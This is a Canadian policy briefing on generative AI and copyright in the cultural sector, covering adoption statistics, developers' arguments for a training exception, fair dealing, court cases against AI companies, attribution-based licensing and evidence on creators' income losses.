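Cultural businesses seem to use AI more than most. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 42.3 per cent of businesses in information and cultural industries reported using it over the previous year, up from 35.6 per cent in the 2025 survey. The figure for all businesses was 19.2 per cent.

However, this category is much broader than the arts. Film, sound recording and publishing, including software publishing, make up only about 40 per cent of it, according to Mehdi and colleagues. The AI users in the category most often used chatbots and data analysis, which may have little to do with making art. Vu and Laghaei (2026) found in *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* that firms in arts, entertainment and recreation were among the least likely to use AI in 2024. Statistics Canada surveyed only businesses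 with employees, so its figures leave out artists who work alone.

Individuals are ahead of organizations in adopting AI. *Putting AI to work* (Roach, 2026) reports that 35.9 per cent of workers across the economy used generative AI in their jobs in the year to March 2026. Statistics Canada noticed a similar gap a year earlier and suggested that some workers were adopting AI without waiting for their employers. Participants in Banff likewise said that in culture, individual creators used AI while many organizations had no policy on it.

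More detailed evidence on the arts comes from Compétence Culture, the Quebec skills organization run by council member Pascale Landry. It held a meeting on AI for all branches of culture in 2024, then opened a survey in January 2025. (The Independent Media Arts Alliance dated the survey to 2024, perhaps because of the meeting.) Artists, managers, producers and freelancers could answer until 31 January, according to TVRM's *Une consultation sectorielle pour façonner l'avenir culturel à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*. The study covered 500 people, and Compétence Culture's *L'IA transforme déjà les arts et la culture* (2025) gives the main results:

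- 57 per cent did not use AI or did not know how to.
- 62 per cent expected their organization to use it more.
- 83 per cent thought their occupations would change and adapt to AI.
- 30 per cent saw a threat to creation, especially those in research, creation and production.
- 55 per cent had trouble working out which AI skills they needed, and 54 per cent had trouble finding suitable training.

Employees and self-employed workers gave different reasons for holding back from using AI. Thirty-six per cent of employees cited a lack of expertise in their organization, while 46 per cent of the self-employed cited personal concerns. Training could solve the lack of expertise, but it would do little to address an illustrator's objection to how developers built the tool.

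People chose whether to answer the survey, so those with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. Almost half of the respondents were managers, and about half worked in Montreal. The results are nearly two years old. The share of all Canadian businesses using AI rose from 12.2 to 19.2 per cent between the spring surveys of 2025 and 2026, so the 57 per cent is probably too high now.

Small organizations may have the most to gain, because one employee often does several jobs. A three-person theatre company, for example, could use AI to translate a programme, subtitle a recording and draft a grant report. But small employers are less likely to train their staff to use AI. Statistics Canada found that, among AI-using businesses of all kinds, 24 per cent of those with one to four employees had done so, compared with 68.1 per cent of those with at least 100.

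### Where assistive AI becomes generative

Some participants in Banff worried more about generative AI than about assistive AI. The two terms overlap, because "assistive" describes what a tool does for a worker and "generative" describes what it produces. La Forge's image tool is both. A concept artist might use it to sketch ten castles before painting one, and a studio manager might use it to avoid hiring a concept artist.

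The Canadian Animation Guild, a union, told ISED that there might be room for tools that make artists more efficient without automating their work. But it also pointed out that animators must promise clients that their work doesn't infringe copyright. They can't check the data used to train a model that a studio tells them to use, so even a tool that only assists artists can leave them with a copyright problem.

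Vu and Laghaei think the greater risk to creative workers comes from customers outside the sector. People readily use AI for tasks in which mistakes matter little, and a café owner may not mind a slightly odd drawing on a poster if it is free. Such "good enough" work could reduce the number of entry-level and freelance jobs in which illustrators learn their trade. A council that approved only assistive tools for artists would not change how these customers use AI.

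Wider use of AI does not require a copyright exception. According to the CDCE's report, the Toronto start-up Moonvalley trains its video models only on licensed material and pays artists, so a film studio can use AI without relying on unlicensed work. Large developers say they cannot train general-purpose models this way.

### What Google and Cohere asked for

Hemmadi (2024) reported in *AI developers seek copyright carve-outs from Ottawa* that Google, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere argued in the federal copyright consultation that AI training does not infringe copyright, and asked for an explicit exception. ISED published the submissions from Google and Cohere, which differ in some details.

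| Question | Google | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Is training already lawful in Canada? | Yes, mainly as fair dealing for research | Yes, because copyright does not protect facts and patterns |
| What should Parliament add? | An exception for research and commercial use | An exception for all kinds of works and uses, but no right to bypass paywalls or other access controls |
| Should developers need a licence? | No | No, and "remuneration would not be appropriate" |
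| Should they disclose the works they use? | No, because website owners can opt out of training | No, or at most the broad categories of data |

Both companies called training lawful but still asked for an exception because they wanted to remove legal doubt before investing. Canadian fair dealing covers only a list of purposes, and Cohere worried that some commercial training might not fit any of them.

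The Canadian Press was still using these submissions to describe the companies' positions in June 2026. Cohere has also argued, in a US lawsuit brought by news publishers, that nothing in the complaint suggests any real customer would use its products to infringe copyright, according to MLex's *Cohere moves to dismiss news publishers' US infringement claims* (2025). That argument defends how customers use the model and does not cover how Cohere trained it.

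The law professor Michael Geist also favours an exception, and text and data mining is one of the three subjects of his submission to the consultation, *Canadian Copyright in the Age of Generative AI*. The House of Commons industry committee had earlier recommended allowing computer analysis of lawfully acquired works, a recommendation Google cited. Colleges and Institutes Canada argued that anyone with lawful access to a work should be free to mine it, and gave the example of a Quebec college that uses AI to identify marine species. An exception for research alone would satisfy some of these supporters, but not Google or Cohere.

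### Learning and copying

Developers first argue that a model learns patterns and does not republish works. Software splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), so "indistinguishable" becomes "in", "distinguish" and "able". During training, the software adjusts a huge set of numbers until they reflect how tokens relate to one another across the training text. Google told ISED that the finished model contains no copy of the training data, and Cohere compared the process to a person learning from a book. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts or language patterns in it, so on this view the developer takes nothing the author owns.

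The licensing body Access Copyright told ISED that training uses the copyright owner's rights and that fair dealing does not cover it. A developer has to copy a novel to train on it, whatever the model retains afterwards. Developers reply that nobody reads this copy in place of the book, so it doesn't cost the author a sale.

Google's statement that a model contains no copies is too strong. In the same submission, it acknowledged that models occasionally reproduce existing works, which would be hard to explain if the models retained only general patterns. Google called this a rare bug that developers can reduce, for example by removing duplicates from the training data. Removing duplicates should work well for a novel that appears online once, but less well for a famous lyric that thousands of people have quoted.

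Many artists worry more about imitation than about exact copies. The Canadian Animation Guild found the names of its members and of well-known Canadian cartoonists, such as Kate Beaton, on a list of artists linked to the image generator Midjourney. It concluded that the developer had trained the system to mimic them. Google responds that copyright has never protected style. This is a good legal argument, but it doesn't help a cartoonist who loses commissions to imitations of her drawings. If copyright is meant to protect creators' income as well as their exact words and images, this argument does less to justify training on their work than developers suggest.

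### Millions of licences

The second premise is that developers could not get permission even if they tried. Google called a licensing requirement "essentially impossible" because models need so much data and no complete record exists of who owns what. It also rejected collective licensing, arguing that no collective covers everything on the web and that developers would avoid the kinds of work that needed a licence. Cohere added that legal uncertainty favours global companies rich enough to buy exclusive access to data.

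Libraries have run into similar problems on a smaller scale. The Canadian Federation of Library Associations told ISED that publishers' high prices and poor tools hold back university researchers, and that libraries pay repeatedly for different uses of the same material. The University of New Brunswick's libraries complained to ISED about inconsistent and increasingly restrictive licences. The libraries' evidence is more persuasive than the developers' because they have no AI product to sell.

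Rights holders can answer that licences for training already exist. The Animation Guild noted that companies selling stock photos and fonts charge one fee for ordinary use and another for AI training, and Moonvalley has shown that a developer can build a video model from licensed work. A developer could reply that a video model needs a film catalogue, while a general language model also learns from old forum posts, whose authors nobody can find to ask for a licence.

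Both sides have a point, but about different works. Permission is hardest to get for anonymous web pages and easiest for commercial songs and books, which have known owners and often a collective to deal with. The difficulty of getting permission at scale therefore better supports an exception for works whose owners can't be found than one for all works. Google told ISED that no single work is essential to training. If so, one novelist's refusal would have very little effect on a model, though refusals by most novelists could have a large one.

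### Training abroad

According to Cohere, companies do most commercial text and data mining in countries with more favourable laws, such as the United States, Japan, Israel and South Korea. The company argued that if Canada required licences, developers would train elsewhere and Canadian rights holders would receive no new income.

Copyright is only one reason for an AI company to choose a country, however. Cohere cited a ranking in which Canada had slipped from fourth to fifth place in AI, largely because it lacked computing infrastructure. The company blamed copyright uncertainty for part of that shortage, but electricity and investment surely matter too. Countries seen as permissive also set limits. GoodBot, a group focused on technology users' interests, told ISED that Singapore requires lawful access to the works and that Japan may require consent when a use unreasonably harms the owner.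 Cohere is also being sued for copyright infringement in the United States.

Developers can still fairly reply that a Canadian licensing rule might not apply to copying in a Texas data centre. Canada could instead set conditions for selling AI products to Canadians, as the European Union does. But a developer that would accept such conditions to sell across the EU might not accept them for Canada's smaller market. University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa told The Canadian Press that Canada may be waiting to see what others do because it is "just not big enough" to choose its own approach to copyright.

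Trade talks could also limit that choice. In March, Miller did not answer when asked whether Canada would oppose or support an exception if one came up in negotiations with the United States.

### Canadian works in the data

The last premise concerns culture. Google warned that if developers can't use recent works freely, they may turn to books more than a century old, whose copyright has expired, and their models could then repeat outdated ideas about race and gender. In its submission to ISED, OCAD University asked the government to study this risk. For Canada, the fear is that a student who asks an AI system about Newfoundland novels will be told about American ones instead.

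An exception would allow developers to use Canadian works but would not require them to. They can already copy most of the open web in practice, yet the heritage committee's French-speaking witnesses still found that models understood their cultures poorly. Even with an exception, a few thousand Acadian songs might make little difference among millions of American ones.

Supporters of an exception can fairly reply that small companies and universities are the most likely to build an AI system for Acadian French and the least able to pay for licences. An exception would help these developers if the recordings were already online, but if they were on tapes in a community radio station, developers would still need money to digitize the tapes and the station's cooperation.

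## What the evidence says on training law, licensing and creative work

No Canadian court has ruled on whether the law already allows AI training without permission. If it does, an exception for training would change little. While this is unsettled, developers have little reason to buy licences they may not need. How much creators need the licence fees depends partly on how AI is affecting their work. There are many forecasts of that effect but very few Canadian measurements.

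### Fair dealing, applied to news articles

A developer that copies articles without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. In Canada, the most likely exception is fair dealing, which the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes as a two-step test. The court first decides whether the copying served a purpose listed in the Copyright Act: research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism or review, or news reporting. If it did, the court weighs six factors to decide whether the copying was fair.

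If a developer copied 200,000 articles from a Toronto newspaper's website to train a chatbot, research would be the fair dealing purpose that fits best. The developer would cite CCH, the Supreme Court of Canada's 2004 decision about a law library that photocopied legal material for lawyers. The court called fair dealing a right of users that judges must not read narrowly, and it accepted that lawyers can do research for profit. On that reading, a company might be doing research when its software analyses how reporters use language, even if it plans to sell the result. The newspaper would reply that the developer, unlike the lawyers, wanted to build a product rather than learn what the documents said.

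The Supreme Court has since set a low bar for this step, so the case would probably turn on fairness.

| Factor | What the developer could argue | What the newspaper could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Software analyses the articles and nobody reads the copies. | The developer is building a commercial product. |
| Character | The copies stay inside the company. | The developer copies in bulk and may keep the files for later models. |
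| Amount | Each article is a minute part of the training data. | The developer copies every article in full. |
| Alternatives | Newspapers old enough to be out of copyright can't teach a model about current events. | The developer could hire people to write training material. |
| Nature of the work | News consists largely of facts, which nobody owns. | Reporting is expensive, and some of it is behind a paywall. |
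| Effect on the work | A chatbot doesn't replace a newspaper. | People who read a chatbot's summary may never visit the newspaper's site. |

The CCH decision would help the developer in two more ways. The Supreme Court held that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to whether copying is fair, so the newspaper couldn't win just by showing that it sells one. The court also held that the effect on the market is important but is not the most important factor.

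American judges have given market effects more weight. Ross, a start-up, used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool, and the trial court in their dispute called market effects "undoubtedly the single most important element", according to the law firm Fasken (2025). Fasken thought a Canadian court would probably have reached the same result by a different route. An appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

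Two other American judges sided with Anthropic and Meta over the training of language models. In Anthropic's case, the judge relied heavily on the view that training puts books to a new, "transformative" use. The law firm Smart & Biggar says that reasoning does not transfer easily to Canada. American fair use is not limited to a fixed list of purposes, but a Canadian developer must show that its copying serves a listed purpose before a court considers whether it was fair.

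A recent Indian decision is closer to Canadian law. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused a news agency's request for a temporary order against OpenAI, finding on a preliminary view that training on the agency's articles was fair dealing. Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, notes that the judge based this finding on CCH, including its acceptance of commercial research. Geist, who favours an exception, argues that Canada should reject the heritage committee's consent requirement and let the courts deal with training.

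The decision supports developers' position, but a Canadian court could rule differently. It is not final, and the judge replaced the six Canadian factors with three questions: whether OpenAI used the articles only for training, whether that use harmed the agency commercially, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. The agency also offered no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue. A Canadian newspaper that could show such losses would have a stronger case.

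### The publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI

The first Canadian lawsuit over training generative AI on copyrighted works began in late 2024. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI include Torstar (the owner of the Toronto Star), The Globe and Mail, Postmedia, The Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada. Stephens's *No Surprise* lists four claims: that OpenAI infringed copyright, got around technical protections, broke the websites' terms of use and unjustly enriched itself. A finding of fair dealing would defeat the copyright claim but not necessarily the other three.

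So far the courts have ruled only on whether the case belongs in Ontario. OpenAI argued that it was not located in the province, did no business there, and had crawled websites and trained its models elsewhere, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). In November 2025 Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court dropped four OpenAI companies from the case but kept six. The judge's reasons, according to the copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), were that some of the companies did business in Ontario, the publishers had an arguable case that infringement took place there, and contracts connected with the dispute were made there.

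The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The publishers can now pursue their claims, though OpenAI could still ask the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the jurisdiction dispute.

These rulings left open whether the Copyright Act covers what OpenAI did. Justice Kimmel relied on an earlier Supreme Court case in which sending material from Canada could create a sufficient connection to the country. But Cassels noted that the case concerned the right to communicate a work to the public, not the right to copy it. Sookman cites Federal Court decisions in which only the place where someone makes the copy counts. On that view, if OpenAI's crawler ran on a server in Iowa and made a copy there of an article stored in Toronto, the copy would not infringe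 Canadian copyright, even if an Ontario court had jurisdiction over OpenAI.

The Federal Court appears to have taken this narrower view in another case on 24 November 2026. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court struck out a proposed class action by four authors against Meta because the company had copied their books and trained its Llama models in the United States. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, and a search in early December 2026 found no other report of the ruling. Canadian Lawyer's *Kerry Clare et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* confirms only that the lawsuit existed. Similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec.

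If other courts agree, the Copyright Act would apply to a developer that trains in Montreal but not to one that trains in Texas. Creators could not use it against the largest AI companies, even if training is not fair dealing. Canadian developers would face a legal risk that their American competitors avoid, and would have a stronger argument for an exception.

More cases are on the way:

- VerticalScope, which owns online forums, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the scraping of its content, according to Mach (2026), in *VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content*.
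- News publishers brought a case against Anthropic in Ontario in October, as CP24's *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026) reports.
- A visual artist has proposed a class action against Stability AI, Midjourney, Google and Runway AI over millions of images, according to Canadian Lawyer.

A court must certify a class action before one person can sue on behalf of many. By February 2026, no court had certified any of the proposed AI copyright class actions filed in 2025, according to *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the law firm that represents the news publishers.

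A trial in the OpenAI case could produce most of the missing evidence, including which articles the company copied, where it stored them and how much revenue the publishers lost. Appeals would probably follow, so the culture council might meet several times before the courts give a final answer. Parliament could change the law first, or the parties could settle, which would pay the publishers but leave everyone else without a ruling.

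### What the ministers have said about copyright

Miller seems content to leave the law as it is. According to the CLC, at the Banff summit in March 2026 he did not intend to reopen the Copyright Act and wanted creators to be paid, but would not rule out an exception. Elsewhere that month, he told reporters that the existing law "does and should protect" creators, according to The Canadian Press.

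In June his spokesperson had no update on the government's plans. Taleeb Noormohamed, Solomon's parliamentary secretary, told Global News that it was better to get the policy right than "to rush something out the door that satisfies no one". A search in early December 2026 found no newer statement from either minister on an exception.

Miller did not say that training without permission is illegal, though his remark about current law sounds like the rights holders' position, and both News Media Canada and the CDCE took his comments as a sign that he was close to their view. If the courts decide that such training is fair dealing, or that the Copyright Act doesn't apply to training abroad, many creators will be paid only if developers choose to pay or the government finds another way to make them.

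A law other than the Copyright Act could regulate how AI developers use copyrighted content. According to Global News, amendments proposed in 2023 to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have given the government that power. The bill died, but the proposal shows that ministers were willing to consider this approach. They could do so again, for example by setting conditions for AI products sold in Canada.

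### Dividing a payment by influence

Licensing at scale requires a way to divide the money among rights holders. Musical AI, council member Sean Power's company, uses an approach called attribution-based licensing. Rights holders license their songs to a developer, who trains a model on them. When a customer generates a track, software estimates how much each song in the training data contributed to it, and the developer pays the rights holders in proportion.

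Suppose a music service sets aside $1 for every generated track. The software attributes 30 per cent of one track to song A, 20 per cent to song B and 50 per cent equally to 10,000 other songs. Song A earns 30 cents, song B earns 20 cents and each of the others earns 0.005 cents. After 1,000 similar tracks, each of those others would have earned 5 cents. Song A's 30 cents must then go to at least two groups, because a recording and the song itself often have different owners. If the groups split the money equally, the record label and performer would share 15 cents, and the songwriter and music publisher would share the other 15.

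The percentages are difficult to calculate. A song's influence is the difference it made to the generated track, so the most direct test would be to retrain the model without that song and compare the results. No developer could afford to do this for every song in a large catalogue. Software can instead estimate influence from the model's internal calculations, or look for similarities between the generated track and the training songs. Similarity can mislead, because two songs may share a chord progression that thousands of others also use.

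Scoring songs individually can also understate the contribution of songs that overlap. Suppose songs A and B are two recordings of the same folk tune. Removing either one from the training data changes a generated track by only 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the model can still learn the tune from the other. Removing both changes the track by 40 points. Adding the individual scores would therefore credit the pair with 4 points instead of 40.

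A fairer method, the Shapley value, averages a song's effect over every order in which someone could remove the songs. Removing song A has an effect of 2 points if it is removed first and 38 if it is removed after song B, for an average of 20. Song B also gets 20, so the two shares add up to the 40-point effect of removing both songs. But 20 songs have more than a million possible combinations (2 to the power of 20), so software for a commercial catalogue has to estimate the values.

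Attribution also requires access to the model and a reliable list of its training data, so it suits developers who have agreed to cooperate. It would do little for a songwriter whose work was used to train an older model with undisclosed sources. Once payments depend on attribution percentages, some people will try to increase theirs, perhaps by uploading many slight variations of one song.

Independent researchers could test such software by training small music models with and without chosen songs, then publish how closely its estimates match the measured differences. SOCAN, as Musical AI's partner, would be well placed to ask for this test before its members' income depends on the software's estimates.

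### What developers have paid

Developers buy licences, mostly from large companies. OpenAI has signed deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp, Vox Media and others, according to Stephens. None of the companies he names is Canadian. Many contracts are confidential, but some sums are known from company announcements, court documents and reports in The Wall Street Journal.

| Agreement | Year | Reported value |
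|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | 2024 | More than US$250 million over five years |
| Amazon and The New York Times | 2025 | US$20 million to US$25 million a year |
| Anthropic's settlement with book authors and publishers | 2025 | US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 a book |
| Universal Music and the music generator Udio | 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Warner Music and the music generator Suno | 2025 | Not disclosed |

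The Anthropic settlement is the largest of these. Anthropic paid for past copying from pirate sites and received no licence to train on the books in future. The judge had found that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement is therefore better evidence of the cost of piracy than of the price of training data.

The two music deals also ended lawsuits. Stephens expected OpenAI to use its Ontario appeal to gain time to negotiate licences with the publishers. If developers pay mainly to end or avoid litigation, licence prices will depend on the strength of the legal claims, and a Canadian ruling for developers would lower those prices. A company might still pay for things that fair dealing can't provide, such as an unpublished archive, well-organized files or a steady supply of new articles.

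These deals show that licensing works for companies with large catalogues and lawyers, but they are weaker evidence that it can work for everyone. Amazon's payment is roughly 1 per cent of The New York Times Company's annual revenue. At the same rate, a weekly newspaper with revenue of $500,000 would receive about $5,000 a year, and negotiating the contract could use up much of that. A collective licence would spread this cost over many papers, but someone would first have to persuade a developer to buy it.

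A voluntary trial could test whether that is possible. Copibec and several French-language publishers, for example, could offer one licence for a few thousand books and report how many authors agreed, which developers bought it, what it cost to run and how much each author received. The council would learn more from those figures than from another announcement by a multinational record label.

### Measured effects on creative work

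Some evidence of lost work comes from creators' own accounts. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026), a CNN report based on interviews with more than a dozen artists, describes AI-generated artwork taking business from artists on those platforms. Interviews like these can show how artists lose customers, but they can't measure how many artists are affected.

Two studies of online freelancing give better estimates. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) analysed about 1.4 million job posts on a large international platform between July 2021 and July 2023. It compared work that AI could easily do with work that relied more on manual skills. In the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent relative to the comparison group. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after the main image generators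 appeared.

The comparison group matters because a weak economy could have reduced all kinds of freelance work. If job posts for writing fall by 25 per cent while posts for other work fall by 4 per cent, AI might explain the 21-percentage-point difference but not the whole decline. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. It also counts advertised jobs, not income, so it misses an illustrator who keeps her clients but has to charge them less.

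In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) tracked the jobs and income of freelancers on the platform Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the most affected occupations, such as proofreading and copy-editing, freelancers took on about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less than freelancers in less affected occupations. A record of good work did not protect freelancers from these losses.

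Together these studies are good evidence that generative AI reduced demand for some freelance creative work soon after it arrived. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect in 2026, because AI systems have improved greatly since the data ended and clients have had more time to change their habits. Online platforms also handle many small, standardized jobs, such as a logo or a product description, which are easier to automate than a novel or a season at a theatre. Neither study measured the Canadian cultural sector.

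### Exposure and forecasts

Statistics Canada's 2026 study by Mehdi and colleagues covers Canada, but it measures exposure to AI, not jobs lost. The researchers considered how many of a job's tasks AI could do, and how far AI would help the worker instead of doing the work. Someone who writes routine descriptions of game items might score high for exposure and low for help. A creative director might also have many exposed tasks, but would still have to choose between ideas and be responsible for the result.

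The study's figure for video games, more than 70 per cent of jobs, is therefore not a forecast that those jobs will disappear. A studio could use AI to make the same game with fewer people or a larger game with the same staff. The choice depends on costs, union contracts and how many more games people want to buy.

The CISAC forecast that creators often quote comes from a 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy. It estimated that by 2028 AI would put at risk 24 per cent of music creators' income and 21 per cent of film and television creators' income. Canadian groups have cited different figures, probably because the study gave one for each sector. The estimates depend on the consultants' assumptions about how quickly AI-generated works would spread and how often they would replace human ones.

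Canada could replace some of this guesswork with its own measurements. Statistics Canada could use anonymized tax records to track the incomes of self-employed illustrators, translators and composers from 2019 onwards, and compare them with those of dancers or stage actors, whose live work AI can't easily do. The pandemic would complicate the comparison because it closed theatres while illustrators could work from home, so researchers would need several comparison groups. They would also have to include people who left the arts, because a study of working artists alone would miss those who had lost the most.

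Even good income data would not show whether unlicensed training caused an illustrator's losses, because a model trained only on licensed drawings can also take her commissions. In court, a newspaper would need narrower evidence, such as evidence that readers stopped visiting its site because a chatbot had summarized its articles. The cause of the loss also affects which remedy the culture council should recommend. Licence fees pay people whose work goes into a model, but an illustrator who has lost clients may need new contract protections, retraining or income support, whether or not any developer used her drawings.
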